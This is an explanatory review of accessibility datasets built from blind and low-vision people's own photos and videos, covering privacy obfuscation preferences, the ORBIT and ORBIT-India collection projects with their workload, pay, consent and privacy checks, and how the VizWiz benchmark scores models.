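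Participants liked pixelation least. Their preference for blurring over pixelation was statistically significant in five of the ten categories, including medical conditions and identity information. Preferences otherwise varied with the picture, and there was no statistically significant preference between blurring and masking in any category. Participants also felt more comfortable sharing every type of picture after applying their preferred method. For photos of a credit card or passport, median comfort on a seven-point scale rose from 1 to 3 for sharing with strangers and from 4 to 7 for sharing with family.

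This evidence does not justify making blurring the default for bank cards. Participants rated their comfort based on a spoken comparison, and Das and colleagues did not test how well each method hides anything. Blurred text can sometimes be recovered, whereas a solid black shape removes the text completely. A good tool would have to tell people that the method they feel safest with may protect them less.

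Blind users also need a way to know whether the hiding worked. For *Trying to Piece It Together* (2025), Alharbi, Cheong and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people and held focus groups with 16 about how to detect errors in it. Most participants had little use for descriptions of an object's colour, size or distance, which they found vague and designed around sight. They preferred to hear the object's name, any text or logo on it and what else was nearby, so they could compare this with what they knew of the room.

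### Who decides what is private

The main objection to this research is that sighted researchers have decided what counts as private. The VizWiz-Priv team built its categories from earlier lists and its own reading of 120 photos, and does not report asking any blind people to review the categories. In the study by Das and colleagues, three sighted researchers wrote the picture descriptions, although a blind or visually impaired colleague checked them. Zhang, Stangl and colleagues (2024) similarly complain in *Designing Accessible Obfuscation Support for Blind Individuals' Visual Privacy Management* that existing tools for hiding private content were designed without blind people's input.

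This criticism applies only partly to BIV-Priv, because Stangl says that its props represent information that blind people themselves consider private, as identified in the group's earlier research. In Zhang's study, 12 blind people also tried editing private pictures, including some from BIV-Priv, with a prototype that worked with a screen reader. Somebody has to see a photo to trace the outline of a letter in it, but that person does not have to decide whether the letter is private.

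The most convincing reply is to let each user choose what to hide. Murrugarra-LLerena and colleagues suggest adjustable thresholds, and Das and colleagues propose personal rules that users can reverse, such as always blurring identity documents. Participants in Alharbi and colleagues' study would probably insist on that control, because they strongly rejected automatic prompts to hide things as potentially coercive. Personal rules would also suit the software, since the models Tseng and colleagues tested were much better at finding a named object than at identifying private things without being told what to look for.

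## ORBIT: blind people film their own belongings

In 2020 and early 2021, the ORBIT project (Object Recognition for Blind Image Training) asked blind and low-vision people to film their belongings so that researchers could develop teachable object recognisers, apps that learn to find a user's own things. City, University of London led the project and Microsoft funded it, as Stevenson announced in *ORBIT project is working with UK's blind and low vision people*. Unlike VizWiz users, ORBIT's contributors knew from the start that they were making a dataset.

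### Why the project needed new data

Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *ORBIT*, describe three steps in making a teachable recogniser:

1. Developers train a model on many people's belongings, with only a few examples of each, so that it gets good at learning new objects quickly.
2. A new user films some of their own things, and the app adapts the model to those examples.
3. The user points the phone at a scene, and the app picks one of the user's things for each frame of the video.

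To train and test a model this way, researchers need several examples of each object, several objects from each person, and a record of who owns what. Theodorou and colleagues point out that an app choosing between only two objects would be right half the time by guessing.

No existing collection met these needs. VizWiz has no object labels or repeated examples. The standard few-shot learning datasets have repeated examples, but of tidy subjects such as drawn characters and well-framed web photos, and models already scored above 80% on one of them. For the closest match, one blind and one sighted person had photographed 19 objects in two settings. Massiceti and colleagues thought this was enough to show that the idea could work but too little for a dependable app.

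The team also couldn't launch an app first and keep what its users filmed, as the VizWiz researchers had done with photos. VizWiz worked from its first day because people answered the questions. A teachable recogniser depended on software that was not yet accurate enough to use, and researchers needed the data to improve it. Contributors therefore had to film their belongings before there was a usable app to give them.

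### Why video

A blind person taking a photo has one chance to get the object into the picture. A 25-second video contains about 750 still images, so the object is likely to appear in some of them, and researchers can discard the rest. Filming once also takes less effort than taking several photos, and a model may learn an object's three-dimensional shape from the changing view.

The videos mostly captured their objects. Massiceti and colleagues checked 121 testing videos from 11 people and found that, in the average video, at least half of the object was in frame about 84% of the time, and the object was missing about 1% of the time. Nobody asked the same people to take photos, so the videos can't be compared directly with photos.

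A full set of videos from one person took up about half a gigabyte on the phone and needed Wi-Fi to upload. A camera moving around a room may also pick up private things that a single photo would miss.

### How to film an object by touch

People can feel where their own hand is without seeing it, so the team had contributors use one hand as a target for the camera. For a training video in the first phase, contributors had to:

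1. put the object on a clear surface and rest one hand beside it as an "anchor"
2. hold the phone in the other hand, as close to the object as possible, and start recording
3. draw the phone slowly back until it reached their body at shoulder height
4. turn the object to show another side, bring the phone back to the anchor hand and repeat

Starting close makes the camera easier to aim, and pulling it straight back tends to keep the object in the picture. The app ticked every five seconds to help contributors time each turn. For something large or fixed, such as a front door, they moved themselves instead of the object.

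Contributors had to film each training video on a different surface. If someone always filmed their keys on the same blue tablecloth, a model might learn to recognise the tablecloth instead of the keys.

Testing videos show the object among other items, as it would be when its owner is looking for it. In the first phase, contributors had to arrange a scene with at least five other items and film it in two ways. For a "zoom" video, they rested a hand in the scene and pulled the phone back from it. For a "pan" video, they took the hand away and swept the phone from right to left by turning their upper body.

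### The pilot and Phase 1

The team first tested filming techniques with eight blind or low-vision people in their homes. Each person filmed five objects during a 90-minute visit. Together they made 193 videos, according to ORBIT's *Datasets*. None of the objects were blurred or badly lit, which Theodorou and colleagues suspect was partly due to the quality of Apple's cameras or the researcher's presence.

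In the pilot, some people panned across a scene until the object came into view and then held the phone still, probably because they had put the object there themselves and knew where it was. This could bias a model trained on the videos toward predicting that objects appear only in the last few seconds, so the team told later contributors to film the whole scene rather than the object.

The eight participants had no trouble thinking of things to film, so the team asked for ten objects per person in Phase 1. This was weak evidence for doubling the number, because the participants had needed to think of only five and had known about the task before the visit. With eight videos of each object, each person was asked to film 80 videos.

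Phase 1 ran in the United Kingdom from May to July 2020. ORBIT's recruitment notice described an app that would let "thousands of visually impaired people" contribute. The team aimed for 100 contributors and got 48. Another 64 people showed interest and then dropped out, 43 of them after receiving the instructions and 21 after installing the app. Those who stayed reported studying the instructions at length and still being unable to remember everything.

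The 48 contributors sent in 3,448 videos of 390 objects. A full set was ten objects, each with six training videos, one zoom video and one pan video. The total is 90% of the 3,840 videos that 48 full sets would contain, but only two people supplied a full set, and seventeen had no complete objects. Some contributors worried about quality and filmed far more than necessary, while 17% recorded no testing videos. Theodorou and colleagues call the training videos from that 17% "useless", because the team could not use them to evaluate a model.

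### Three experiments to cut the workload

Before Phase 2, the team used the Phase 1 videos to work out how much less data it could ask participants to collect. It trained a leading few-shot model on different portions of the data and measured how often the model recognised objects in testing videos.

Theodorou and colleagues first examined how the number of objects per person affected accuracy. When the training data included up to 11 objects from each person, the model was right 46.32% of the time. When they capped the training data at five objects per person but still tested the model on everyone's full set, accuracy fell to 41.18%. They considered this loss relatively small and expected better training methods to recover some of it, so they halved their request from ten objects to five.

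The cap was a reasonable trade, but the model lost about a ninth of its correct answers. The cap also reduced the total training data, so the experiment could not show whether five objects each from twice as many people would have worked just as well, which is presumably what the team hoped to collect. Massiceti and colleagues later found that a cap of six or more objects per person worked about as well as no cap.

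The researchers then varied the number of training videos for each object:

| Training videos per object | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36.21% |
| 2 | 43.57% |
| 4 | 46.61% |
| 6 | 46.32% |

The second video added more than seven percentage points, and the next two together added three. The last two of the six videos contributors had been making brought no improvement. These results would have justified asking for four, but the team asked for five, partly because five videos of each of five objects is easy to remember.

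Finally, the researchers compared the two kinds of testing video and found that accuracy was 46.32% with zoom videos and 27.20% with pan videos. The object is out of view for most of a pan video, so the model has to detect whether the object is present as well as identify it. Separating these problems would have required sighted people to mark the frames in which the object appears, which would have taken more time and money. The team dropped the pan videos, which also gave contributors one less technique to learn.

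The decision to drop the pan videos is the hardest to defend using the scores. A low score may mean that a test is unfair, but it may also mean that the task is difficult, and someone looking for lost keys might well sweep the phone across the room. The project later hired a company to draw boxes around the objects in testing videos anyway. Massiceti and colleagues also leave scenes that contain none of the user's objects to future research, which pan videos would have helped with. The better argument for dropping the videos is that contributors were already struggling with the instructions.

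The team also stopped asking everyone to film two large or immovable objects. Just under half of the contributors had filmed none, and the directions for filming them made the instructions longer.

### Phase 2

The second phase took place in several English-speaking countries, first in October and November 2020 and again in January 2021. The team now asked for seven videos of each object and told people to record the two testing videos first, wherever they normally kept the object, so they didn't have to arrange a scene. The app showed seven slots to fill and stopped each recording after 20 or 30 seconds, down from a limit of two minutes in the earlier version. It also worked better with VoiceOver, Apple's built-in screen reader, which now read out the right filming instructions at the right moment.

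| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal for contributors | 100 | 125 |
| Actual contributors | 48 | 52 |
| Objects requested per person | 10 | 5 |
| Videos requested per person | 80 | 35 |
| Objects received | 390 | 271 |
| Videos received | 3,448 | 1,380 |
| Average videos per person | 72 | 27 |

The goal of 125 videos had already been reduced from 300. The reduction did little to increase recruitment, since an international appeal brought in only four more people than the British one.

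The new procedure solved the problem of missing tests, as contributors now submitted both kinds of video. Theodorou and colleagues also suggest that the simpler instructions may have reduced drop-out, but their figures do not support this. They count 64 drop-outs in Phase 1 and 32 in Phase 2, but 43 of the Phase 1 drop-outs left before installing the app, while all of those in Phase 2 had installed it. Among people who installed the app, 21 of 69 (30%) left without filming in Phase 1, compared with 32 of 84 (38%) in Phase 2.

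Theodorou and colleagues also report that most Phase 2 contributors completed their videos. That is hard to reconcile with the first round, in which 21 people sent an average of 20 of the 35 videos requested. The 31 people in the second round averaged 31 videos, much closer to a full set.

### Payment

In Phase 1, people who completed the task received a £50 Amazon voucher, plus £10 for each person they referred who also completed it. Theodorou and colleagues do not report how many vouchers they gave out or how strictly they defined completion. These details matter because only two people had supplied everything on the list.

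The Phase 1 contributors seemed to be older people who were comfortable with technology and already used AI apps. The team guessed that these contributors understood why such data was valuable, and decided to use the benefit to the community as the incentive. In the first round of Phase 2, the team replaced the voucher with a £25 donation to the contributor's choice of five charities. Several contributors complained that they wanted to be paid directly for their work.

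In the second round, a charity recruited people through its prepare-for-work programme, gave them technical help and paid the equivalent of £25 directly to each person who finished. The number of participants rose from 21 to 31, fewer than the charity had expected. Recruitment and support changed at the same time as payment, so it is impossible to tell how much of the increase was due to the money. Massiceti and colleagues mention only the donations in their datasheet, a standard form that describes how a dataset was made.

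The complaints seem justified. The evidence that contributors would work for a good cause came from people who had signed up when £50 was on offer. In ORBIT's *Phase 2 data collection*, the team also said it would donate only if the contributor recorded all 35 videos. Someone who stopped at 34 would have helped the researchers almost as much but earned nothing for themselves or for charity. The team estimated in those instructions that the work would take about an hour, but in ORBIT's other version it estimated about two hours.

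### Who could take part

Contributors needed an iPhone or iPad with iOS 13.2 or later, according to Vision Australia's (2020) advertisement for the study. The team had built the app around Apple's accessibility features, which made it easier for blind people to use but excluded anyone with only an Android phone. Theodorou and colleagues acknowledge that requiring an expensive device and a stable internet connection could further marginalise some people.

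The recruitment notice for Phase 1 also required fluent English and excluded anyone with a cognitive impairment. That exclusion is awkward for a disability-first project, because some blind people have cognitive impairments and would use the same apps.

The team's advertising probably narrowed the group further. Microsoft Research (2020) posted an appeal on AppleVis, a site for blind and low-vision users of Apple products, and the project emailed people who already used one of Microsoft's assistive tools. Unsurprisingly, the contributors turned out to be good with technology. Outsiders cannot check how representative they were, because the released dataset does not include anyone's age, gender or degree of sight.

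### Consent and withdrawal

Before filming, contributors read an information sheet in the app and agreed to a consent form, under which any videos the team approved would "become part of an open dataset". This wording is much more specific than what is known of the VizWiz disclaimer. The consent points listed by Massiceti and colleagues do not mention commercial use, which the dataset's licence allows. Contributors could perhaps have guessed that commercial use was possible, since the instructions named Seeing AI, Microsoft's recognition app, as an example of what their videos would help to build.

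People could stop at any time without giving a reason, and they could delete videos through the app until the collection period ended. After that, ORBIT's app guide explained, deleting a published video would remove only the copy on the contributor's phone. According to the datasheet, people could still email the researchers to have their data deleted from the server. The listed consent points don't mention that copies already downloaded would stay in circulation.

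The university also kept some information that it did not publish. ORBIT's privacy statement told contributors that the university would store identifiable information about them for ten years after the study, and that their rights to access, change or move their information were limited to keep the research reliable.

### Checking the videos

A researcher watched every video before release and rejected those that contained personally identifiable information (PII) in the footage or label, included anything offensive or inappropriate, or never showed the object. Some rejected videos had people in the background, and others showed names or QR codes on cards. The server deleted these files, and the app asked the contributor to film again. In Phase 2, the team trimmed a few videos instead of rejecting them, such as one of a car whose licence plate was visible only at the start and end. The deleted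 videos cannot leak, unlike the original photos behind VizWiz-Priv.

Checking 100 videos took about an hour. Theodorou and colleagues apply this rate to a project with 300 contributors. If each person filmed five objects seven times, the team would receive 10,500 videos and need 105 hours to check them, or nearly three weeks of full-time work. Theodorou and colleagues describe 300 contributors as a tenfold increase, but it is only about six times the number in either phase.

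A funded project can afford three weeks of work, so the greater concern is how accurately anyone can check a video in 36 seconds. The average video lasts 22 seconds, which leaves 14 seconds to decide after one viewing. In the VizWiz study, trained reviewers often disagreed about which still photos were private, and Theodorou and colleagues do not describe a second person checking ORBIT's videos.

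The university's data protection assessment rated the risk to contributors as low. Massiceti and colleagues go further in the datasheet, stating that the dataset contains no sensitive data and that nobody could identify a contributor, even indirectly. Both claims are too strong. Their list of objects includes an insulin pen, an inhaler, hearing aids, artificial eyes and a cannabis vape battery, which can reveal a lot about someone's health, and one label mentions a bus stop in Ottawa.

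The team also organised the files by contributor, which a teachable recogniser requires, so a viewer can see many of one person's belongings together, filmed on several surfaces, probably at home. Most strangers could do little with this, but a friend or neighbour who recognised the home could learn what else the person owns.

### The released dataset and its contributors

The team released the data on 7 April 2021 under CC BY 4.0, an open licence that requires users to credit the source. The smaller pilot dataset is available only to researchers who ask for it.

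The open release has two versions. The full version contains 4,733 videos of 588 objects. The benchmark dataset, which is for comparing models, contains 3,822 videos of 486 objects, and researchers usually quote these figures. To produce it, Massiceti and colleagues removed 504 pan videos, 20 videos shorter than a second, and 387 videos of objects without at least two training videos and one zoom test video. The last step removed all remaining contributions from 20 people, though their videos are still in the full version.

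Different sources give different numbers of contributors:

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 100 | People in the two phases, adding Theodorou and colleagues' figures of 48 and 52 |
| 97 | People in the full version |
| 77 | People in the benchmark dataset |
| 67 | "Users" in the benchmark dataset, after Massiceti and colleagues merged some people |

The 3,822 videos came from 77 people. Twelve of them had only one object left, so a recogniser would have had nothing to distinguish it from. Massiceti and colleagues merged these people with each other, or with people who had two objects, until every "user" had at least three. The figure of 67 counts the resulting groups of belongings, and is ten lower than the number of people. *The ORBIT India Dataset* (India, Grayson and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later Indian version, gives an unexplained figure of 72 that matches none of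 the counts in the original papers. The original papers do not explain the drop from 100 to 97 either.

Because blind people chose what to film, the dataset includes objects that a sighted team drawing up a list in advance would probably have missed, such as a tambourine. Keys, remote controls, wallets and guide canes were among the most common objects. Contributors also filmed Braille displays, a guide dog's harness and a device that signals when a cup is nearly full. After the researchers grouped similar objects, more than half of the groups contained only one item, such as the tambourine or a tin of baked beans.

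Researchers have since used the videos for work other than teachable recognisers. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025), for example, uses 1,069 clips from 51 contributors to test general-purpose AI models.

### Eight questions for other projects

Theodorou and colleagues end with eight questions for anyone planning a similar dataset. In plain words, they are:

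1. Can you afford to pay and support the contributors properly?
2. How will you help them understand what the data is for?
3. Will they come to see themselves as having a part in developing the technology?
4. Are you asking for more work than the machine learning really needs?
5. Could existing AI make the work easier for them?
6. Is your collection app so closely tied to one procedure that nobody else can reuse it?
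7. How will you include people in other parts of the world?
8. How will you protect privacy and confidentiality?

The project dealt best with workload. It measured how much the extra videos added and stopped asking for some that added little. It also made an effort to explain the work to participants through tutorials, live filming sessions and an optional lecture on how AI works, though few people came to the live sessions.

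ORBIT did worst at reaching people around the world, because it offered only an English-language app for Apple devices. It also made little use of AI to help with filming. The app could tell contributors how long they had been recording but not whether the object was in the picture, even though earlier researchers had built tools that could. On pay and support, the team missed its recruitment goals in both phases and misjudged what contributors wanted in return. The team published the app's code but concedes that other projects would need significant effort to adapt it.

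It is harder to judge whether contributors felt part of the technology's development. Theodorou and colleagues warn against "drive-by" data collection, in which researchers take what they need and the community sees no benefit, but at the time they could not offer contributors even a prototype. A tool of the kind contributors were helping to build now exists. India and colleagues describe Find My Things, a working app that lets blind people teach a phone to find their belongings.

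None of the eight questions covers whether contributors should help decide who may use their videos after release. The ORBIT team chose open release before it wrote the consent form, and anyone who wanted narrower terms could only decline to take part.

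## ORBIT-India: the method moved to India

The original ORBIT contributors lived mainly in the UK and Canada, and all needed an Apple device. Between July and December 2023, a team from Swansea University and Microsoft Research repeated the project with 12 blind or low-vision people in India, which has the largest blind population of any country. Gesu India, a PhD student, led the work. The contributors filmed 76 of their belongings in 587 short videos. The team split these into 105,243 still images, released them openly on 1 July 2024, and presented a paper about the project in April 2026 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction.

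### What the team changed

The filming technique stayed much the same, and contributors again filmed each object both on a clear surface and among other things. India and colleagues adapted the Find My Things app, which people in the UK and Canada had already tried on iPhones. More than 90% of smartphone users in India have Android phones, so the team rebuilt the app for Android and offered it in Hindi as well as English. On Android, the cameras are worse on average, and the app could not turn on the phone's light automatically in a dim room.

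The biggest improvement was audio guidance on framing, which ORBIT's app had lacked. The new app made a sound when it detected the object, then used more sounds and vibrations to help the user keep it in view. One man said the guidance let him record videos on his own for the first time. Another contributor found the mixture of sounds, vibrations and screen-reader speech overwhelming.

The guidance also influenced what people filmed. One contributor found that tiled floors caused errors in the app, so he put his objects on a mat. Another used a whiteboard to avoid patterned backgrounds. The dataset may therefore contain fewer tiled and patterned surfaces than the contributors' homes do.

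A researcher reviewed each submission within 24 to 48 hours and described the result to the contributor, including the lighting and the object's position. The team also held weekend "Datathons", audio-only Zoom sessions of up to two hours in which people filmed one or two objects together. ORBIT had already offered live group training over Zoom and listed the times for India.

The review was stricter than ORBIT's, and contributors had to refilm a video if the object was out of view for more than half of it. The object is completely missing from only 1.11% of the released images, partly because of this re-recording.

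India and colleagues asked each person for eight videos of each of ten objects, or 80 videos in total. Their model needed only five videos of each object, and the other three were spares. The paper attributes this procedure to ORBIT's second phase, but the workload is that of the first phase, which ORBIT had cut to 35 videos. Theodorou and colleagues had also found that first-phase contributors struggled to think of ten different objects.

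Only four of the 12 people filmed at least ten objects. Another four filmed one object each, which is too few for a teachable recogniser. Seven people supplied 70 of the 76 objects, so the dataset mostly reflects their homes.

### What the images add

The dataset includes objects that would rarely appear in a British collection, such as a steel drinking glass, a bangle, a bottle of hair oil, an Indian banknote and a belan (rolling pin). The man who filmed the belan expected an ordinary app to call it a stick. The team kept most labels as contributors had typed them, including "cain" for a cane and "trofi" for a trophy, so that developers could prepare for the spellings people actually use.

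But these are nearly all of the distinctly Indian objects on the list. Most of the rest are things like earphones, chargers, glasses and wallets. The recruitment email had suggested saris, but nobody submitted one. One woman considered filming a dress but decided it would be useless to other people, because shops might not stock the same pattern for long. Like several other contributors, she wanted to help the community, but this aim may have discouraged them from filming the personal things that a teachable recogniser is meant to find.

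India and colleagues also contrast the electronics in the two datasets, describing ORBIT as containing Alexa speakers, AirPods and Amazon Fire TV remotes, and their own dataset as reflecting cheaper Android devices. Yet their own list of objects includes an Alexa speaker, AirPods and an Amazon Fire remote. They based the comparison on their impressions of 100 random ORBIT images, so it can suggest differences but is less suited to measuring them.

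The surroundings may be more useful than the objects. Some toothbrushes sit near the kitchen sink, which the researchers link to large families sharing one bathroom. Many images are dim, and the team left them unedited because a recogniser would have to work with cheap phones in poorly lit rooms. One contributor filmed in the dark, hoping the app would learn from it. The team later added a low-light alert, which helped people film but presumably made the later videos less typical.

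There is some evidence that existing recognition apps work badly in India. *Exploring the Experiences of Individuals Who are Blind or Low-Vision* (India, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) asked seven people in India to use such apps for a week and report what happened. The participants judged 41 of 67 tasks unsuccessful, and some said the apps did worse on things specific to India. But many of the tasks involved ordinary objects such as laptops and keys, and only 14 of 33 screenshots from failed tasks were clear and well lit and showed the whole object. Bad framing may explain as many failures as unfamiliar objects do.

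In the 2026 paper, the researchers do not train or test a model on ORBIT-India, so the benefit of the new images remains unmeasured. They suggest taking models trained on the original ORBIT videos and testing them on the Indian ones. That would be a good use for the dataset, which is small for training but could reveal a large drop in accuracy.

### Who could not take part

Eleven of the 12 contributors came from India's largest cities, and ten had university degrees. Nine were men, and nobody was older than 37. India and colleagues describe most of the contributors' families as low- to middle-income, but only five of the 12 had incomes below about INR 500,000 a year, roughly the national median. The team acknowledges that the dataset lacks rural homes and the clay pots, oil lanterns and rope beds found in them, and that it underrepresents women's belongings.

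The entry requirements explain much of this. People needed their own Android phone, about 700 MB of free storage and about 600 MB of internet data. They had to know Hindi or English and have no other disability that affected participation. They also had to have used TalkBack, Android's screen reader, regularly for over a year, although the recruitment email had asked for six months.

The TalkBack rule may have excluded more people than the phone requirement did. Empower's *Keynote Speakers*, a conference page from 2023, summarises a talk by Ajit Narayanan, who leads an accessibility team at Google. He notes that each of the billion active Android phones in India comes with a screen reader, but describes screen reader use among blind people there as "extremely low". People who had never used a screen reader could not have helped to build this dataset, though they could still benefit from a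 talking recogniser.

The app was another barrier because the software it used to make filming accessible runs only on mid-range and expensive Android phones. Half of the people whose phones could run it reported overheating or a draining battery. One man's phone sometimes switched off, and during a Datathon it had to run the camera, Zoom and an internet hotspot at once.

Language probably excluded people too. India has more than 121 languages. The team offered the app in Hindi, but only one contributor used it in that language. The team recruited through email lists and WhatsApp groups about disability, which mainly reach people who are already online. The researchers suggest working through village administrations and local charities in future, and recruiting speakers of regional languages, who would be more likely to film local newspapers and packaging.

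They also propose free Wi-Fi points, submission by Bluetooth and shared phones. These ideas are sensible, but a shared phone at a public kiosk would not be enough on its own. Contributors would need to take the phone home, because the dataset is missing their belongings and rooms.

### Finding and masking private details

Gesu India reviewed every video twice, frame by frame, and flagged 88 that might contain PII. The team discussed the doubtful cases, masked details in 68 videos, and discarded one that was very dark and had private details throughout. Some of the others were harmless because nobody could identify the suspicious item even at maximum zoom.

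For most of the 68, the researcher drew an outline around the sensitive part and blurred only that. A framed family photograph on a wall, for example, could stay visible with only the faces blurred. Where five or more private items were close together, she blurred the whole area. After splitting the videos into images, she checked every image again. She spent 300 hours on inspection, labelling and annotation, or about half an hour per video. This was about seven times as long as the 12 contributors together spent on filming and related tasks, which took them about 42 hours.

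The team found PII in 3,995 images, or 3.80% of the total. Elsewhere, the paper gives the number as 3,999.

| | Clear surfaces | Cluttered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 75,994 | 29,249 |
| Images with PII | 2,093 | 1,902 |
| Share with PII | 2.75% | 6.50% |

India and colleagues point out that the clear surfaces produced more private images than the cluttered scenes, but only because there were many more images of them. The rate in cluttered scenes was more than twice as high. A certificate or an addressed envelope is more likely to be in view where someone normally keeps their things than on a table they have just cleared. The cluttered scenes, which are more realistic, therefore need the closest checking.

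The researchers also compare their 3.80% with rates of 10% or more in earlier collections and attribute the lower rate to their contributors' caution. The comparison is misleading because it sets video frames against separate photos. If a letter is visible for a few seconds, most frames in the video may still contain no PII. Of the 587 videos, 68 (11.6%) had PII, close to the 12.4% of photos in VizWiz-Priv. That count also excludes videos the team sent back for re-recording because they showed several faces or other private details throughout.

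Blurring cannot remove every clue to a contributor's identity. The paper lists each contributor's age, sex, degree of sight and objects beside a code from P1 to P12. The download page, *The ORBIT (Object Recognition for Blind Image Training)-India Dataset* (2024), describes public folders with codes in the same form, and its example file for P1 matches an object on P1's list in the paper. Someone who knew a contributor from a mailing list could probably identify their folder and see inside their home. ORBIT reduced this risk by withholding these details.

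The team also promises larger images on the download page. The current ones are 224 pixels square, cropped from frames with about 40 times as many pixels. Print that is too small to read now could become legible, so the team should check the larger images again before releasing them.

### Whose judgement of privacy should prevail

One contributor filmed two trophies from his workplace that showed his full name and his employer's address. He submitted the videos knowingly because he was proud of them. Another filmed in his family's living room, where photographs and graduation certificates were on display. He did not consider the room private because, he said, "that's where my guests come and sit."

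The trophies are the harder case. The name on them was the man's own, and it is somewhat patronising for sighted researchers to tell a blind adult that he may not share it. But publishing it would also have linked him to everything else in his folder, including his home and the belongings of anyone who lived with him, and he may have been thinking only about the trophies. The team blurred the details, which seems the right default because an open release is permanent and a recogniser can learn the shape of a trophy without its owner's name. Still, the researchers were in regular contact with contributors, so they could have explained this link and asked him what he wanted.

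The contributor's judgement should count for less in the living room, because the relatives in the photographs have interests of their own that he could not waive for them. Sharing the footage also lets strangers download and search photographs that a guest would see only for an evening. India and colleagues observe that families and communities negotiate privacy together in many cultures. If so, the team should have asked the family as well as the contributor, but the paper doesn't mention doing this.

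The researchers present the living room as an example of a communal idea of privacy common in Indian households. They may be right, but one of the 12 contributors filmed only in neutral parts of the home. A woman avoided filming her keys in case a number was visible. Another contributor was careful to keep clothes out of view, much like the American interviewee who checked her photos for a bra. With so few people, it is easier to see differences between individuals than between countries.

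Trust in the researchers may matter as much as culture. In the week-long study, participants were told not to send screenshots containing private information, but five of the 70 they sent contained some. Two participants had not noticed, while the others knew and said they trusted the researchers with it. Trusting a small team with a bank letter does not imply consent to publish it.

The same study found a clearer cultural difference in how people felt about using the apps around others. Five of the seven participants felt uncomfortable using them in front of sighted friends and relatives, some of whom took it as a sign of distance. One man who had been cheated over money used an app to check his groceries and receipts, but not in a shop owned by a family friend, because it would have felt like "breaking someone's trust". For him, refusing help could be more awkward than giving up some privacy,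 and an app that processes everything on the phone would not remove that awkwardness.

### Pay

Contributors could choose either INR 500 (about £5) or six months' access to the app's finding feature. In her recruitment email, Gesu India estimated that filming ten objects would take 1.5 to 2 hours, but people spent 3.5 hours on average and up to five. Those who also gave a 45- to 60-minute interview could receive another INR 300 or three more months of access.

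The hourly rates below are calculated from these figures, not published by the team. They assume that the person took the money and received the full amount.

| Work | Payment | Time | Calculated hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filming, as advertised | INR 500 | 1.5–2 hours | INR 250–333 |
| Filming, on average | INR 500 | 3.5 hours | INR 143 (about £1.43) |
| Filming, longest case | INR 500 | 5 hours | INR 100 |
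| Interview | INR 300 | 45–60 minutes | INR 300–400 |

Participants therefore earned at least twice as much for an hour of talking about the work as for an average hour of doing it. Recording took only five to ten minutes per object, so much of the remaining time probably went on instructions, repeated videos and technical problems. If people left early, the team paid them for each object they had submitted, but the paper does not give the rate.

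In its first phase, ORBIT had offered British contributors £50 for the same 80 videos, ten times as much. Prices and wages are lower in India, so equal pay in pounds is not the only fair standard. A median-income household with one person working 40 hours a week would earn roughly INR 240 an hour. If two people each worked those hours, they would average INR 120 each. By that rough measure, INR 143 is low but not extraordinary. It is harder to justify for mostly university-educated people whose knowledge the project depended on, especially as the work took about twice as long as advertised.

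Three people chose access to the app. The team interviewed two of them, and neither had used the finding feature, although both liked the idea. Offering a working tool was an improvement on ORBIT, but the tool is worth little as payment to someone who does not use it, and access ends after six months.

### The charge of extraction

*The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) explains Couldry and Mejias's idea of "data colonialism", which holds that taking data and labour from poorer countries through digital platforms continues older colonial patterns. India and colleagues accept that data projects often take value from marginalised communities without giving them a fair share of the benefit or control.

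Their own project is open to the same charge. Microsoft Research staff helped run it, and Microsoft and a British research council supported it with a jointly funded award. The team told contributors that technology companies would be able to use the videos. In return, contributors received a small payment or temporary use of an app, and the paper does not describe giving them any say over the terms of release.

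ORBIT-India also differs in important ways from the work described in the Latin American study, in which people prepare data for AI producers overseas. Its contributors could themselves use the technology they were helping to improve. Open release allows an Indian university or start-up to use the videos without asking Microsoft. Without such data, recognisers would still be trained on videos from British and Canadian homes. The fairness of the exchange depends largely on whether better tools reach blind people in India, which nobody has yet shown.

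In response, India and colleagues mainly propose including more people, with support for cheaper phones, poor connections and more languages. They also want researchers to design ethical rules with local communities instead of importing Western ideas of privacy. These steps would make a future dataset more representative. But their recommendations do not cover higher pay, ownership or a share in decisions about later use, and recruiting more people on the same terms would not answer the complaint.

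Other projects have tried to go further and found it difficult. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) follows Tattle, an Indian civic-technology group, as it builds datasets with the people who contribute to them. It argues that treating contributors as experts means paying them as experts. Tattle has also explored ways for contributors to govern the data collectively, but it is still unclear what rights they should have and whose views should prevail.

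*The Human Labour of Data Work* (2025), about a collection of dishes from around the world, argues that contributors should own their data and warns that promises of "increased representation" need scrutiny. But the collection's organisers had trouble paying people spread across many countries. ORBIT-India had a working payment system and only 12 contributors, all in one country, so its team could have paid for the extra hours and asked each person who should be allowed to use the videos.

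## How AI models perform on blind people's photos

Nobody has yet measured what ORBIT-India's images add, but researchers have tested many models on the older VizWiz and ORBIT collections. There is strong evidence that researchers can use such photos to find where AI models fail. The evidence that developers can fix those failures by training on the photos is less consistent, and there is little evidence that the improvements reach the apps blind people use.

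### How VizWiz scores an answer

The VizWiz benchmark scores a model's answer to each question by comparing it with ten answers from crowdworkers. The score is the number of matching answers divided by three, up to a maximum of 1. A model's accuracy is its average score over all the questions.

Eight workers gave the colour in the photo as "white" and two as "light purple". A model that answers "white" gets full marks, because three matches are enough. "Light purple" has two matches and earns 0.67. "Lilac" earns nothing because no worker gave that answer, even if it is the best description. A full-sentence reply would also earn nothing, so testers have to tell chat models to be brief.

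Gurari and colleagues estimated human accuracy at 0.75 by scoring one worker's answers against those of the other nine. A model could beat this score without understanding the photos any better than a person does, because people lose marks for unusual wording, whereas a model can learn which wording is most popular. Based on the paper's figures for how often workers agreed, a model that always gave the most popular answer would score about 0.95.

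### What training on VizWiz changed in 2018

In the first tests, Gurari and colleagues used three leading models trained on VQA 2.0, the dataset built from web photos. The models scored between 0.134 and 0.145 on VizWiz, and between 0.466 and 0.475 after further training on VizWiz. Training the three designs on VizWiz alone worked about as well.

Most of this gain came from learning when not to answer. The model with the highest final score improved its accuracy from 0.06 to 0.78 on unanswerable questions, but only from 0.14 to 0.29 on the open-ended questions that make up most of the dataset. When each question type is weighted by how common it is, unanswerable questions account for about 72% of the improvement.

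Learning when not to answer was real progress, but under this scoring rule, a program that replied "unanswerable" to every question would score roughly a third, more than twice what the models scored before they were trained on any VizWiz photos.

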